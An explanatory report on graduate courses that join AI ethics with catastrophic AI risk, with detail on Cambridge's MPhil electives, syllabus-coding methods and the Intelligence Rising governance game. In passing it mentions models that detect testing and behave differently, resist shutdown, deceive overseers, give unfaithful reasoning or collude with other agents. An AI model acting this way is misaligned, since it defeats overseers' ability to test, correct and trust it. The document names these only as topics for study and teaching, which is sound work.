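# Graduate teaching that combines AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk at university centres

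## The two agendas and the centres that teach them

Graduate courses on the social consequences of artificial intelligence draw on two bodies of research. The first is AI ethics, the study of what is right or wrong in building and using AI. In these courses it mostly means bias, privacy, accountability, power and labour. Much of it concerns present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance or misinformation. The second concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

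A seminar in AI ethics might discuss a bank whose lending model rejects applicants from one district far more often than applicants with the same income elsewhere. Students might ask whether the bank has wronged the rejected applicants if the model had no data on race, and who owes them an explanation. A seminar on catastrophic risk might discuss what evidence a government should demand before a developer may release a model that behaves well in every test but shows signs of detecting when it is being tested.

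AI safety, research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control, overlaps both agendas. A driverless car that fails to detect pedestrians in the rain is a safety problem with no bearing on extinction, and if it fails to detect dark-skinned pedestrians more often, it is an ethical problem too. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used driverless cars to explain the overlap. It held that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, but that fixes for their ordinary faults might carry over to more powerful systems, or might not and leave a false sense of security. It also held that fairness and accountability could become matters of existential safety once AI had much larger effects across the world.

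### How the agendas grew apart

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics in their present form to the mid-2010s. Safety research started from alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated highly capable AI as a threat to human survival. AI ethics came out of older research on how algorithms affect societies, and it grew faster when systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. Critics of the safety field disliked its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now.

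Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that kept the fields apart. The ethics side complained that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety engineers replied that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything they could build into a model. The quarrel became very public in 2023, when a group of researchers objected that an open letter on AI gave too much weight to speculative risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) recounts that exchange and disputes the idea of two camps, partly because there are more than two. Money and rivalry also contribute to the dispute, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute all of it to them.

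Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the separation. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its share of safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. That figure probably overstates the split. The map includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. The finding that contact between the communities depends on a few brokers is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, but the share was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

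### What each field studies

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 3,555 papers that had appeared by July 2025. Their ethics set consists of all 1,775 papers in the proceedings of the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the other 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

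They first compared the vocabulary of the two sets. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and sorted each paper into up to three categories of risk and remedy, once with a scheme made for the paper's own field and once with the two schemes merged. An ethics paper placed in a safety category under the merged scheme suggests overlap. Nobody repeated the sorting independently, so the category boundaries depend on one reader's judgment.

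Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one set of papers. Only the ethics papers covered racial disparity, facial recognition, or people who cannot contest an automated decision. They also contained nearly all the work on managing workers by algorithm, collecting data without consent, and involving affected people in the design of a system. The vocabulary of catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, which also contained nearly all the work on self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents, and language models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

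The two fields still overlap widely. Both work on how to explain what a model does, poor benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but they approach these subjects differently. On governance, the ethics papers deal chiefly with liability and accountability, and the safety papers with keeping systems technically reliable from development through use. Both fields also look for ways to elicit human values and get a machine to follow them, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh single out as perhaps the most striking overlap.

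Shared subjects have produced little conversation. For this part of the study a language model read the full texts and scored each paper from 1 to 4, first on how far it engages with the other field's positions and then on how far it joins the two fields' concerns. Papers with low scores on both, 95.4% of the total, went into a class named "disengagement". The remaining 163 split three ways:

| Class | What the paper does | Papers |
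|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Sets the two fields' concerns side by side without arguing over their differences | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Works on a joint problem and faces the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Attacks the other field's framing | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention the safety field, and 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics. The study defines disengagement, the largest class, as a deliberate refusal to take up the other side's concerns, but a low score cannot establish that. A paper on noisy image labels, for example, may have no reason to discuss surveillance. The scores are therefore better evidence that real exchange is rare than of any motive for avoiding it. The human check on the scores was also not fully independent, because the two researchers revised some of their own judgments after reading the model's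 reasons.

Compartmentalized coexistence is the most relevant class for teaching. One of its typical forms is a partnership in which one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two fit together. A university can do the same if it covers both agendas but teaches each in a separate degree.

The word "safety" causes a further difficulty. A year earlier, the same two researchers had argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) that the field does not have to centre on existential risk. They objected that this framing shuts out people who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and breeds resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the predictions of extinction. They supported their argument with a review of 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, which they sorted into eight kinds of risk.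 The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make an image classifier fail. The few papers that discuss existential risk directly fell into the smallest group, which covers undesirable behaviour by AI systems.

The review's method favoured that result. A database search for "safe", "robust" and "align" returns many ordinary engineering papers, and the review left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people concerned with extreme risk publish. The search closed in November 2023. The 383 papers are therefore good evidence that plenty of work called AI safety does not concern catastrophe, but poor evidence of how much does. The review adds that existential risk still deserves study. Because the term covers both kinds of work, a course in AI safety may discuss catastrophe at length or not at all.

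### Combined centres at three universities

A combined centre is a university centre or institute whose staff work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. The clearest case is at Cambridge, where the university brought three research centres together in November 2023 as the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and very large volcanic eruptions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. It began with a £10 million grant, announced in the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* (2015). The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) is the youngest of the three; Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of British research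 bodies, lists its founding year as 2022. Its staff build AI systems, such as software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the centres merged because no single discipline could both increase the benefits of new technology and reduce its dangers. Dorian Peters, then an associate director of CFI, hoped the centres would "almost model a kind of productive pluralism". The formal arrangement is looser than that, since the Institute for Technology and Humanity describes its structure as an umbrella under which the centres continue work in their respective areas. The institute's degrees are also divided by centre. CSER runs the one in global risk, CFI the two in AI ethics (one of them with the university's Institute of Continuing Education), and CHIA the technical ones. The centres collaborate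 more easily on research. AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CFI and CSER, studies how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society and what policy could do about them.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI only just meets the definition. It opened in February 2021 within the Faculty of Philosophy, with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, and the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI* lists human rights and democracy as its founding themes. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* gives its mission as research on AI ethics "including issues of safety and governance". Catastrophic risk is not among the six research priorities in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Ethics in AI*, which include law and regulation, creativity, health care and the family. The staff listed in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute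 team* mostly work on privacy, law, care, trust and the philosophy of mind. One lecturer, Emma Curran, writes about risk and about duties to people in the far future. The visiting fellows for 2026 included David Thorstad, a philosopher known for papers criticising the case for prioritising existential risk. The seminars cover a wider range of topics. In early 2025, the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI* programme included talks by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, on provably beneficial AI and by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on alignment, in the same term as talks on public shaming online and medical advice from chatbots.

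The same faculty once housed the other agenda too. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked there on existential risk, alignment and AI governance from 2005 until it closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, whose agenda included existential risk and AI, closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. The closures removed two groups of specialists who might have taught the subject alongside the ethicists.

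Stanford spreads this work across several bodies rather than a single institute, including the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Center for Ethics in Society, the Cyber Policy Center, the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which covers AI together with climate change, biological threats and nuclear weapons. People move between them. For example, the programme in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists a talk on the large-scale effects of AI by Rob Reich, a political scientist who belongs to both HAI and the ethics centre. The initiative also teaches, and its *Courses* page includes "Preventing Human Extinction". At Stanford, then, the two agendas meet when an individual teacher combines them in a course.

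### Degrees and ways of attending

The Cambridge MPhil (Master of Philosophy) is a full-time master's degree that usually takes a year or less and, despite its name, can be in almost any subject. It may include core modules, which are compulsory taught units, and electives, which students choose from a list. CFI's MPhil in AI ethics also ends with a dissertation. Cambridge's MSt (Master of Studies) in AI Ethics and Society is a part-time degree for working professionals. They spend four residential weeks in Cambridge, join seminars online and write a dissertation in the last two terms. At Oxford, by contrast, an MPhil normally takes two years, and an MSt is more often a full-time course of under a year.

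A doctoral training centre, or centre for doctoral training, admits a group of research students each year and gives them taught courses, mostly in the first year, before they concentrate on their theses. Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil.

American universities usually number courses by department. A cross-listed course has numbers in two or more departments, so law and computer science students can take it together and count it towards their different degrees. Students can also audit some courses, which means attending without earning credit and usually without doing the assessed work. A university can therefore offer a great deal of teaching on catastrophic risk to anyone interested without requiring any of it for a degree.

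## How to measure catastrophic-risk content in a course

A university can offer a subject without requiring it, so the measured amount of catastrophic-risk content in a course depends on the standard used. The weakest standard is that the course description mentions the subject. The subject may also be offered as an elective or an optional session. It counts as required in class when it takes up a meeting that every student must attend, and as required reading when the teacher assigns a text on it rather than suggesting one as further reading. The strictest standard is assessment, where students must complete marked work on the subject to pass.

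The difference between offering a course and requiring it matters most for whole degrees. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, recorded which courses American undergraduates in AI have to take. A course in AI ethics was compulsory in 37.9% of the 66 majors and 24.1% of the 87 minors. Four of the minors named no compulsory courses and let students choose everything from lists. These figures count courses by type, so they don't show whether any of the ethics courses covers catastrophic risk.

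A compulsory course can easily leave out either AI ethics or catastrophic risk. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a month-long, full-time course that is compulsory for students on the University of Amsterdam's master's degree in AI. It covers the four subjects in the paper's title, so every student studies AI ethics, but all four can be taught without addressing catastrophic risk.

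### Coding rules

Coding a syllabus means sorting its sessions into categories by fixed rules, so that a second reader should get about the same counts. The result is usually a session share, the fraction of a course's sessions spent on a subject.

Under a strict rule, a session counts if its title, description or required reading names catastrophic or existential risk, or an obvious equivalent such as human extinction. Under a broad rule, sessions also count if they cover alignment, rules for frontier models (the most capable models of their time), or testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

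Both rules misclassify some material. The strict rule misses a session on models that resist being switched off if the teacher calls it "oversight". The broad rule includes too much, mainly because of the word "alignment", which different subfields use with different motives and scope, as Roytburg and Miller point out. A class on alignment may cover how to detect a model that deceives its overseers, or how to keep a shop's chatbot polite. It is therefore safest to report both counts.

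Topics shared by the two fields, such as malicious use and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), need their own code. They should enter the strict and broad counts only if the syllabus links them to catastrophe or to a subject under the broad rule. Otherwise, almost any AI course would appear to cover catastrophic risk.

A session with several topics counts in full if any of them concerns catastrophic risk, so the share of sessions tends to overstate the time spent on the subject. A session that dismisses existential risk as a distraction also counts, because students still encounter the idea and an argument about it.

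### One syllabus, several shares

A hypothetical course called "AI and Society" has ten sessions and 20 required readings. Its description lists five themes: bias, privacy, work, alignment and existential risk.

| Session | Subject | Required readings | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI systems can do | 3 | None |
| 2 | Bias in hiring and lending | 3 | None |
| 3 | Privacy and surveillance | 3 | None |
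| 4 | Automation and work | 3 | None |
| 5 | Explaining a model's decisions | 3 | Shared |
| 6 | Alignment | 2 | Broad |
| 7 | Rules for frontier models | 2 | Broad |
| 8 | Existential risk | 1 | Strict and broad |
| 9 | Choice of seminar: catastrophic misuse, or AI and art | 0 | Strict and broad for one option |
| 10 | Essay workshop | 0 | None |

The whole grade rests on one essay. Students choose from eight questions, of which one is about existential risk and one about alignment.

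| Level | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised themes | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Sessions on offer | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Sessions required in class | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Required readings | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Assessed work that nobody can avoid | 0% | 0% |

The figure could be as high as 40% on a generous count or as low as zero on a sceptical one. Adding the shared session would raise the share on offer to 50%. Minimum exposure is the least of a subject that a student can encounter and still pass. Under the strict rule, it is one session and one reading, provided the teacher enforces attendance and reading. If the teacher enforces neither, a student can skip session 8, write about bias and pass without encountering existential risk. Another student on the same course could write the entire assessed essay about it.

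### Electives and the chance of missing the subject

Electives need a different calculation. Suppose a degree lists *n* electives, *k* of them cover catastrophic risk, and each student takes *m*. Suppose also that students choose at random, so that every combination is equally likely. There are C(*n*, *m*) combinations, where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. A student who misses catastrophic risk has taken all *m* electives from the *n* − *k* that do not cover it, which can happen in C(*n* − *k*, *m*) ways. The chance of meeting none is therefore

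C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*).

In a hypothetical degree with ten electives, three cover catastrophic risk. A student who chooses two electives at random has a 21/45 chance, or about 47%, of missing the subject. A student who chooses three has a 35/120 chance, or about 29%.

Minimum exposure is the number of catastrophic-risk electives that students must take whatever they choose. A student avoiding the subject will take the other *n* − *k* electives first, so the minimum is *m* − (*n* − *k*), or zero if that is negative. In the invented degree, students would have to take eight of the ten electives before one on catastrophic risk became unavoidable. Unless students take most of the list, only a core module can raise the minimum.

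Real students choose electives according to their interests and their supervisors' advice, but timetable clashes, full classes and electives that do not run that year limit their options. Interest matters most here because it tends to concentrate the subject among a few people. If 100 students in the invented degree each chose two electives at random instead, the three catastrophic-risk electives would have about 60 enrolments between them, and about 47 students would miss the subject. If 30 enthusiasts took two each, there would also be 60 enrolments, but 70 students would miss it. If 60 students took one each, only 40 would miss it. Distinguishing these cases requires records of what each student chose, because the enrolment totals are about the same.

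The formula also gives the *k* electives equal weight, so an elective with one session out of eight on extinction counts as much as one entirely about extinction. The result therefore depends heavily on the coder's threshold for "covers".

### Earlier surveys of syllabi

Published surveys provide no baseline for catastrophic-risk content, because their categories were designed for other purposes. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), by Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard, is one of the earliest large surveys. According to Lucic and colleagues, it covered 202 technology ethics courses and sorted their content into 15 categories. The five most common were, in order, law and policy; privacy and surveillance; philosophy; inequality, justice and human rights; and AI and algorithms. A class on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could plausibly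 have gone under either philosophy or AI, so readers cannot tell from the totals how often the topic came up.

A companion study by the same three researchers, *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), came closer to measuring catastrophic-risk content. It examined 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical AI courses from 12. The researchers built their categories from the syllabi and settled doubtful cases by discussion. Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics syllabi, automation and robots in 71%, law and policy in 55% and privacy in 32%.

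Garrett and colleagues had no separate category for catastrophic risk when they classified the topics in 31 AI ethics courses. They put superintelligence under "future of AI", along with the future of human jobs, and the existential threat from AI under philosophy and morality, along with human dignity and the meaning of life. The first category appeared in 26% of the courses (about 8) and the second in 45% (about 14), so at most 22 courses covered either one, and the number that discussed extinction may have been much smaller. Garrett and colleagues also warn against treating the percentages as a strong sign of relative importance, since the categories overlap.

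Coding by hand is slow and depends on the coder's judgment. Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, therefore ran a topic model on 166 AI ethics syllabi from around the world. A topic model is a program that finds words that tend to occur together and groups them into topics. Two experts then named each topic, starting from its 15 most probable words. The method can estimate how much of each syllabus belongs to each topic, which is hard to do by hand. The study set no categories in advance, so it had no code for catastrophic risk either. The approach probably suits common themes better than rare ones, because a subject covered in one session of a few courses may supply too few words to form a topic.

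Language models can apply a set of criteria directly, though an early attempt made serious errors in simple counting. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 American syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to score each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria. It did so four times, once each as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. The criteria included bias mitigation, the range of viewpoints in the readings and whether the syllabus gave the instructor's tenure status, but none concerned catastrophic risk.

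When the researchers prompted the model for general statistics, it overcounted the syllabi, so they checked its counts by hand. A newer model would probably count better. However, agreement between the four roles' scores was also only weak to moderate, although the syllabi and criteria were identical. Anyone coding catastrophic risk this way would need to compare the model's labels with human ones and check whether a small change to the prompt changes them.

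More recent surveys still concentrate on subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (2026) covers concerns such as structural inequality and AI's energy use. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, coded courses for the three subjects in their title. They have confirmed 16 suitable courses so far and analysed six in depth. All six covered harms such as bias and surveillance. Professional skills such as communication also appeared across the courses, but teachers often left them implicit in projects and discussions and did not assess them. The invented course has the same gap between what is present and what is assessed. To qualify, a course had to engage with societal impacts "such as bias, fairness, privacy, or governance", so one devoted entirely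 to extinction might not have qualified.

These surveys are also not fully independent, because they share sources. Javed and colleagues took 123 of their 166 syllabi from a public list that Fiesler started, Zare and colleagues used Fiesler's collection to find courses, and Garrett and colleagues drew many of theirs from the syllabi behind the earlier survey. Garrett and colleagues note that such a collection probably overrepresents teachers who are active on social media and willing to share their materials. If several surveys find bias everywhere, this may be partly because they covered some of the same courses.

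There are fewer surveys of safety courses. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) presents an illustrative comparison of nine offerings, including courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. It records each one's level, orientation, teaching and assessment methods, and amount of technical practice. The university safety courses typically introduced how models work, then safety concepts including alignment and robustness, and then ways to test for failures. The paper had no category for catastrophic risk, and most of the dangers that motivate it are present ones, such as false answers, bias and leaked training data.

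Even the simple code for technical practice was hard to apply consistently. Princeton's seminar includes coding projects according to the text, but little or no technical practice according to the accompanying table. The comparison was partly preparation for a seven-week graduate course that Phan and Kamioka's university in Japan ran in 2024. The course's published schedule never mentions catastrophic or existential risk, so its share is zero under the strict rule. Its share is four weeks out of seven under the broad rule, because those weeks include alignment or closely related work.

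### What a syllabus cannot show

Teachers don't always follow the syllabus. They fall behind, follow a student's question or spend ten minutes on a topic that was assigned a whole session. Topics near the end of term are the most likely to be dropped. In most of the technical courses that Garrett and colleagues examined, ethics came within the last two classes, and one teacher listed it for discussion only "if time allows". A coder who credits that course with a session on ethics may be counting one that never took place. Coders can just as easily miss content, since a class on AI governance can turn into an hour about human extinction even if the syllabus doesn't mention it.

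The same course plan can also produce different classes from one year to the next. When the Amsterdam course moved online during the pandemic, its teachers kept the general lectures but found it harder to get students talking about the harm AI can do. Slides, recordings or a classroom observer would show some of these differences, but most surveys have only the syllabus, and Garrett and colleagues sometimes had just a course description.

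Reading lists are similarly limited because they show only what a teacher assigned, which students may not have read. Some teachers include a way to check. At Amsterdam, for example, students read a well-known paper on their own, answered set questions about its claims and evidence, and then compared answers in small groups. Marked work is stronger evidence, but when students choose their own essay questions, it shows only what each student chose to write about.

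## Cambridge's MPhil in Ethics of AI: a compulsory module and free electives

CFI's MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a nine-month master's degree with a single core module. Students also take at least four electives from a list that changes every year, and they choose their own essay and dissertation subjects.

The 2023–24 programme is the best to examine because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the teachers, weeks and a summary for every elective. The year began in October with Michaelmas, the first of Cambridge's three terms. Students presumably took the core module in the first four weeks, since it lasted four weeks and the first electives ran in weeks 5 to 8. Four more electives ran in the first four weeks of Lent, the second term, which starts in January. Students wrote three essays over those two terms. From late Lent onwards, they met twice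 a week to present and discuss their dissertation research, according to the centre's *About the MPhil*. They spent most of Easter, the last term, on the dissertation itself.

Classes take up little of this time. The University of Cambridge currently lists 12 hours for the core module and 6 for each elective, so a student who takes the minimum has 36 taught hours in the whole degree. The degree also includes about 24 hours of student-led seminars on work in progress and 10 hours of individual supervision. The only 2023–24 elective for which CFI listed hours also had six, so the current figures are probably a fair guide to that year.

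### The core module

The core module, "Introduction to the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms", had eight sessions, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Course Content* divides into three parts. The first introduces ethics and the history of AI, and covers whether a technology can be free of values. The second covers current debates, including how bias gets into AI systems, when power relations become a problem, and whether people should defer to AI on moral matters. The third covers AI that crosses borders and cultures or reaches very large numbers of people, and ends by looking ahead.

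This outline does not include catastrophic risk, existential risk, alignment, frontier models or dangerous capabilities, so the module scores zero out of eight under both the strict and the broad rule.

The topic closest to catastrophic risk is a question in the third part about how to anticipate and prepare for "future ethical issues arising from AI". A teacher could spend that session on loss of human control, or equally well on fake videos in the next election. The second part also includes machine ethics, the study of how a machine could make moral decisions. Machine ethics is related to alignment because both require a view of which values a machine should follow, but a class can discuss whether a care robot should lie to a patient without considering whether people could lose control of the robot.

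The outline has no reading list and does not assign its questions to particular sessions. The score of zero means that the published plan did not require the module to cover catastrophic risk, though the subject may still have come up. If the question about the future filled one session and the teacher used it to discuss extinction, the share would rise to one session in eight, or 12.5%. The plan did require the module to cover bias and power, so every student on the degree studied AI ethics, whatever electives they chose later.

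### The eight electives of 2023–24

| Elective | Term | Main subject | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentience and the Robot Rights debate | Michaelmas | Whether a machine could matter morally | None |
| Gender and AI | Michaelmas | Feminist and queer thought as a basis for AI ethics | None |
| Ethical Considerations in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence | Michaelmas | Auditing algorithms for bias | None |
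| Race, Colonialism and AI | Michaelmas | How racism and colonialism shaped the technology industry | None |
| Ethics of AI Prediction | Lent | Ethical questions about the knowledge people gain from AI | None |
| Evaluation of AI Systems: Capabilities, Safety and Generality | Lent | How to test AI systems, including very capable ones | Broad |
| AI Governance: Intelligence Rising | Lent | A role-playing game about the international governance of future AI | Strict and broad |
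| Theories of Socio-digital Design for Human-Centred AI | Lent | How people and computers interact | None |

Most of these codes are easy to assign, but a few need justification. Gender and AI included feminist criticism of transhumanism, the movement that aims to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Bostrom has long been one of the movement's best-known thinkers, so a class on transhumanism could easily cover his arguments about AI and extinction. But the published summary mentions only transhumanist thinking about AI, and a coder who counted every subject that might lead to a discussion of extinction would end up counting most of the list.

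The elective on artificial sentience does not count as teaching on catastrophic risk, because it is about what people might owe to machines rather than harm that machines might cause. Like much writing on existential risk, it deals partly with machines that do not exist yet, but that similarity is not enough to include it.

The evaluation module is harder to classify. John Burden, who ran it, covered the current state of AI testing, why good testing matters to society, and the difficulty of testing larger and more capable systems. These topics need not involve catastrophe, since someone may test a very capable system to find out whether it could help a terrorist or how often it misreads hospital scans. But the module's full title puts "Capabilities" and "Safety" side by side, and together with the concern about increasingly capable systems, this comes close to testing for dangerous capabilities,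 which the broad rule includes. The module is therefore in the broad count but not the strict one. *Course Content* gives the title only as "Evaluation of AI Systems", so a coder who had only that page could reasonably have left the module out.

The summary of Intelligence Rising does not mention catastrophe either. Its phrase "scenarios involving transformative technological change" would on its own justify only the broad code. But under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's briefing for players, everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. Students have to learn the rules before they can play, so it makes sense to treat the rules as required reading, and a loss shared by the whole world is an obvious equivalent of catastrophic risk. CFI did not publish which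 edition the class used, so the strict code depends on the assumption that its rules were similar.

One elective therefore counts under the strict rule and two count under the broad rule. There are 70 ways to choose four electives from eight. The formula from the previous section gives the chance that a student who chooses at random will miss the subject altogether:

| Electives that count | Chance of missing them all with four electives | With five electives |
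|---|---|---|
| 1 (Intelligence Rising) | 35/70 = 50% | 38% |
| 2 (Intelligence Rising and Evaluation) | 15/70 = 21% | 11% |
| 3 (both, plus one more) | 5/70 = 7% | 2% |

None of the other six electives is clearly relevant enough to count as a third, but the last row shows the effect of adding one more relevant module to the list. The column for five electives matters because students could attend more than the minimum of four.

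The timetable changes these odds, because both electives with planned teaching on catastrophic risk ran in Lent. A student who attended all four Michaelmas electives had met the requirement by Christmas without any such teaching. A student who instead chose two electives at random each term had a 17% chance of missing both electives with such teaching and a 50% chance of missing Intelligence Rising.

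CFI also ran a module only if at least three people enrolled. If Intelligence Rising had not run, seven electives would have remained. Only Evaluation would have counted under the broad rule, so the chance of missing the subject would have been 43%. Under the strict rule, the chance would have been 100% because none of the seven would have counted.

Students had to take four electives, so even those who chose both relevant ones had to pick two more from the other six. These students spent 12 of the 36 taught hours, or a third, in modules that meet the broad rule, while others could spend none. Every student therefore studied AI ethics in class, but it was possible to complete the degree without being taught about catastrophic risk.

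### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, who ran the Intelligence Rising module with Haydn Belfield, is a researcher at CSER, Cambridge's existential-risk centre, and has also worked at CFI. The module is therefore a clear example of CSER contributing to the ethics degree. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* traces the game to Avin's 2017 visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well".

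In the earliest versions, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University later added fixed roles, resources and rules. These changes made the games more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed to run one.

In the edition that the briefing describes, the players form four teams: the United States, China, and the technology companies Tencent and Alphabet. Each team has a budget, some AI researchers, and three kinds of power, which the game calls hard, soft and cyber. A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years:

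1. Each team meets alone, gets into character and plans a strategy.
2. The teams negotiate with each other. They can offer to share technology, for example, or threaten sanctions.
3. Each team takes two actions, at least one of them in public. It might draft a law, hack a rival or threaten military force.
4. Each team assigns all its researchers, either to a new basic technology or to a product or capability based on an existing one.
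5. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide which actions and projects succeed. A five or a six is a success.
6. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, and the next round begins.

Technologies in the game build on each other. A team that develops a general language model can turn it into a text-completion product, which adds to its budget, or into automated propaganda, which adds to its soft power. Some choices therefore concern misuse of fairly ordinary AI. Two transformative technologies come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Comprehensive AI services are a large set of specialised systems that could together do the same.

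A team can win by safely developing one of these transformative technologies, or by getting three points ahead of every other team in budget or one kind of power and staying there for a full turn. If a losing condition is met, every team loses. A team that cuts corners on safety may therefore gain the whole advantage of being first while all four teams share the risk. Players can learn from this how a catastrophe might happen even though nobody wants one.

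The game ends with a debrief in which the facilitator reveals whatever the teams had kept secret, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019). Players then judge how well they met their character's goals, discuss what surprised them, and may object to how the facilitator settled an action. Cambridge students played for three weeks and spent the fourth discussing what such an exercise can teach about international governance. Three classes of an hour and a half would total four and a half hours, which is about the length Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives for a full game. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that repeated attempts to shorten it had failed, although a group can finish an abridged version in about three hours.

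### What the games found

By 2019 the designers had run more than 30 events, mostly without fixed rules. A single game often touched on five or more subjects, such as unemployment, surveillance, disinformation, secret research and autonomous weapons. In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. There were also reports that somebody had built AGI, and sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

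In almost all of the more structured games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when they could not say what it was for and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Cooperation on safety helped everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. It was easier when players started early or faced a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that these impressions came from a small number of games whose rules were still changing.

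A later study, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures* in 2025), drew on more games, using the experiences of people who had facilitated 43 of them over four years. A race between companies usually developed in these games. The companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

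One of the same study's main conclusions was that misinformation and bias would cause plenty of trouble well before very powerful AI arrived. A student in this module could therefore see present harms and catastrophic risk as stages of one history and watch early decisions limit later ones. Avin and colleagues had listed that connection among the questions the game was built to explore. Judging by the published summaries, no other 2023–24 elective set out to join the two agendas in this way, and this module was optional.

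The 43 games are weak evidence about the real world. The people who wrote the study also designed and facilitated the game, so they were reporting on their own work and relying partly on their own judgment. Some editions let a team win by getting three points ahead, so racing is unsurprising in those games. The players also varied in how well they knew their roles. Many had some idea of what an American president wants, but fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does.

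Avin and colleagues cite research in which groups who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than people who tried to imagine the other side's position. Those researchers could compare the predictions with what the parties had decided, but nobody can yet do that for a game that runs a decade or more into the future.

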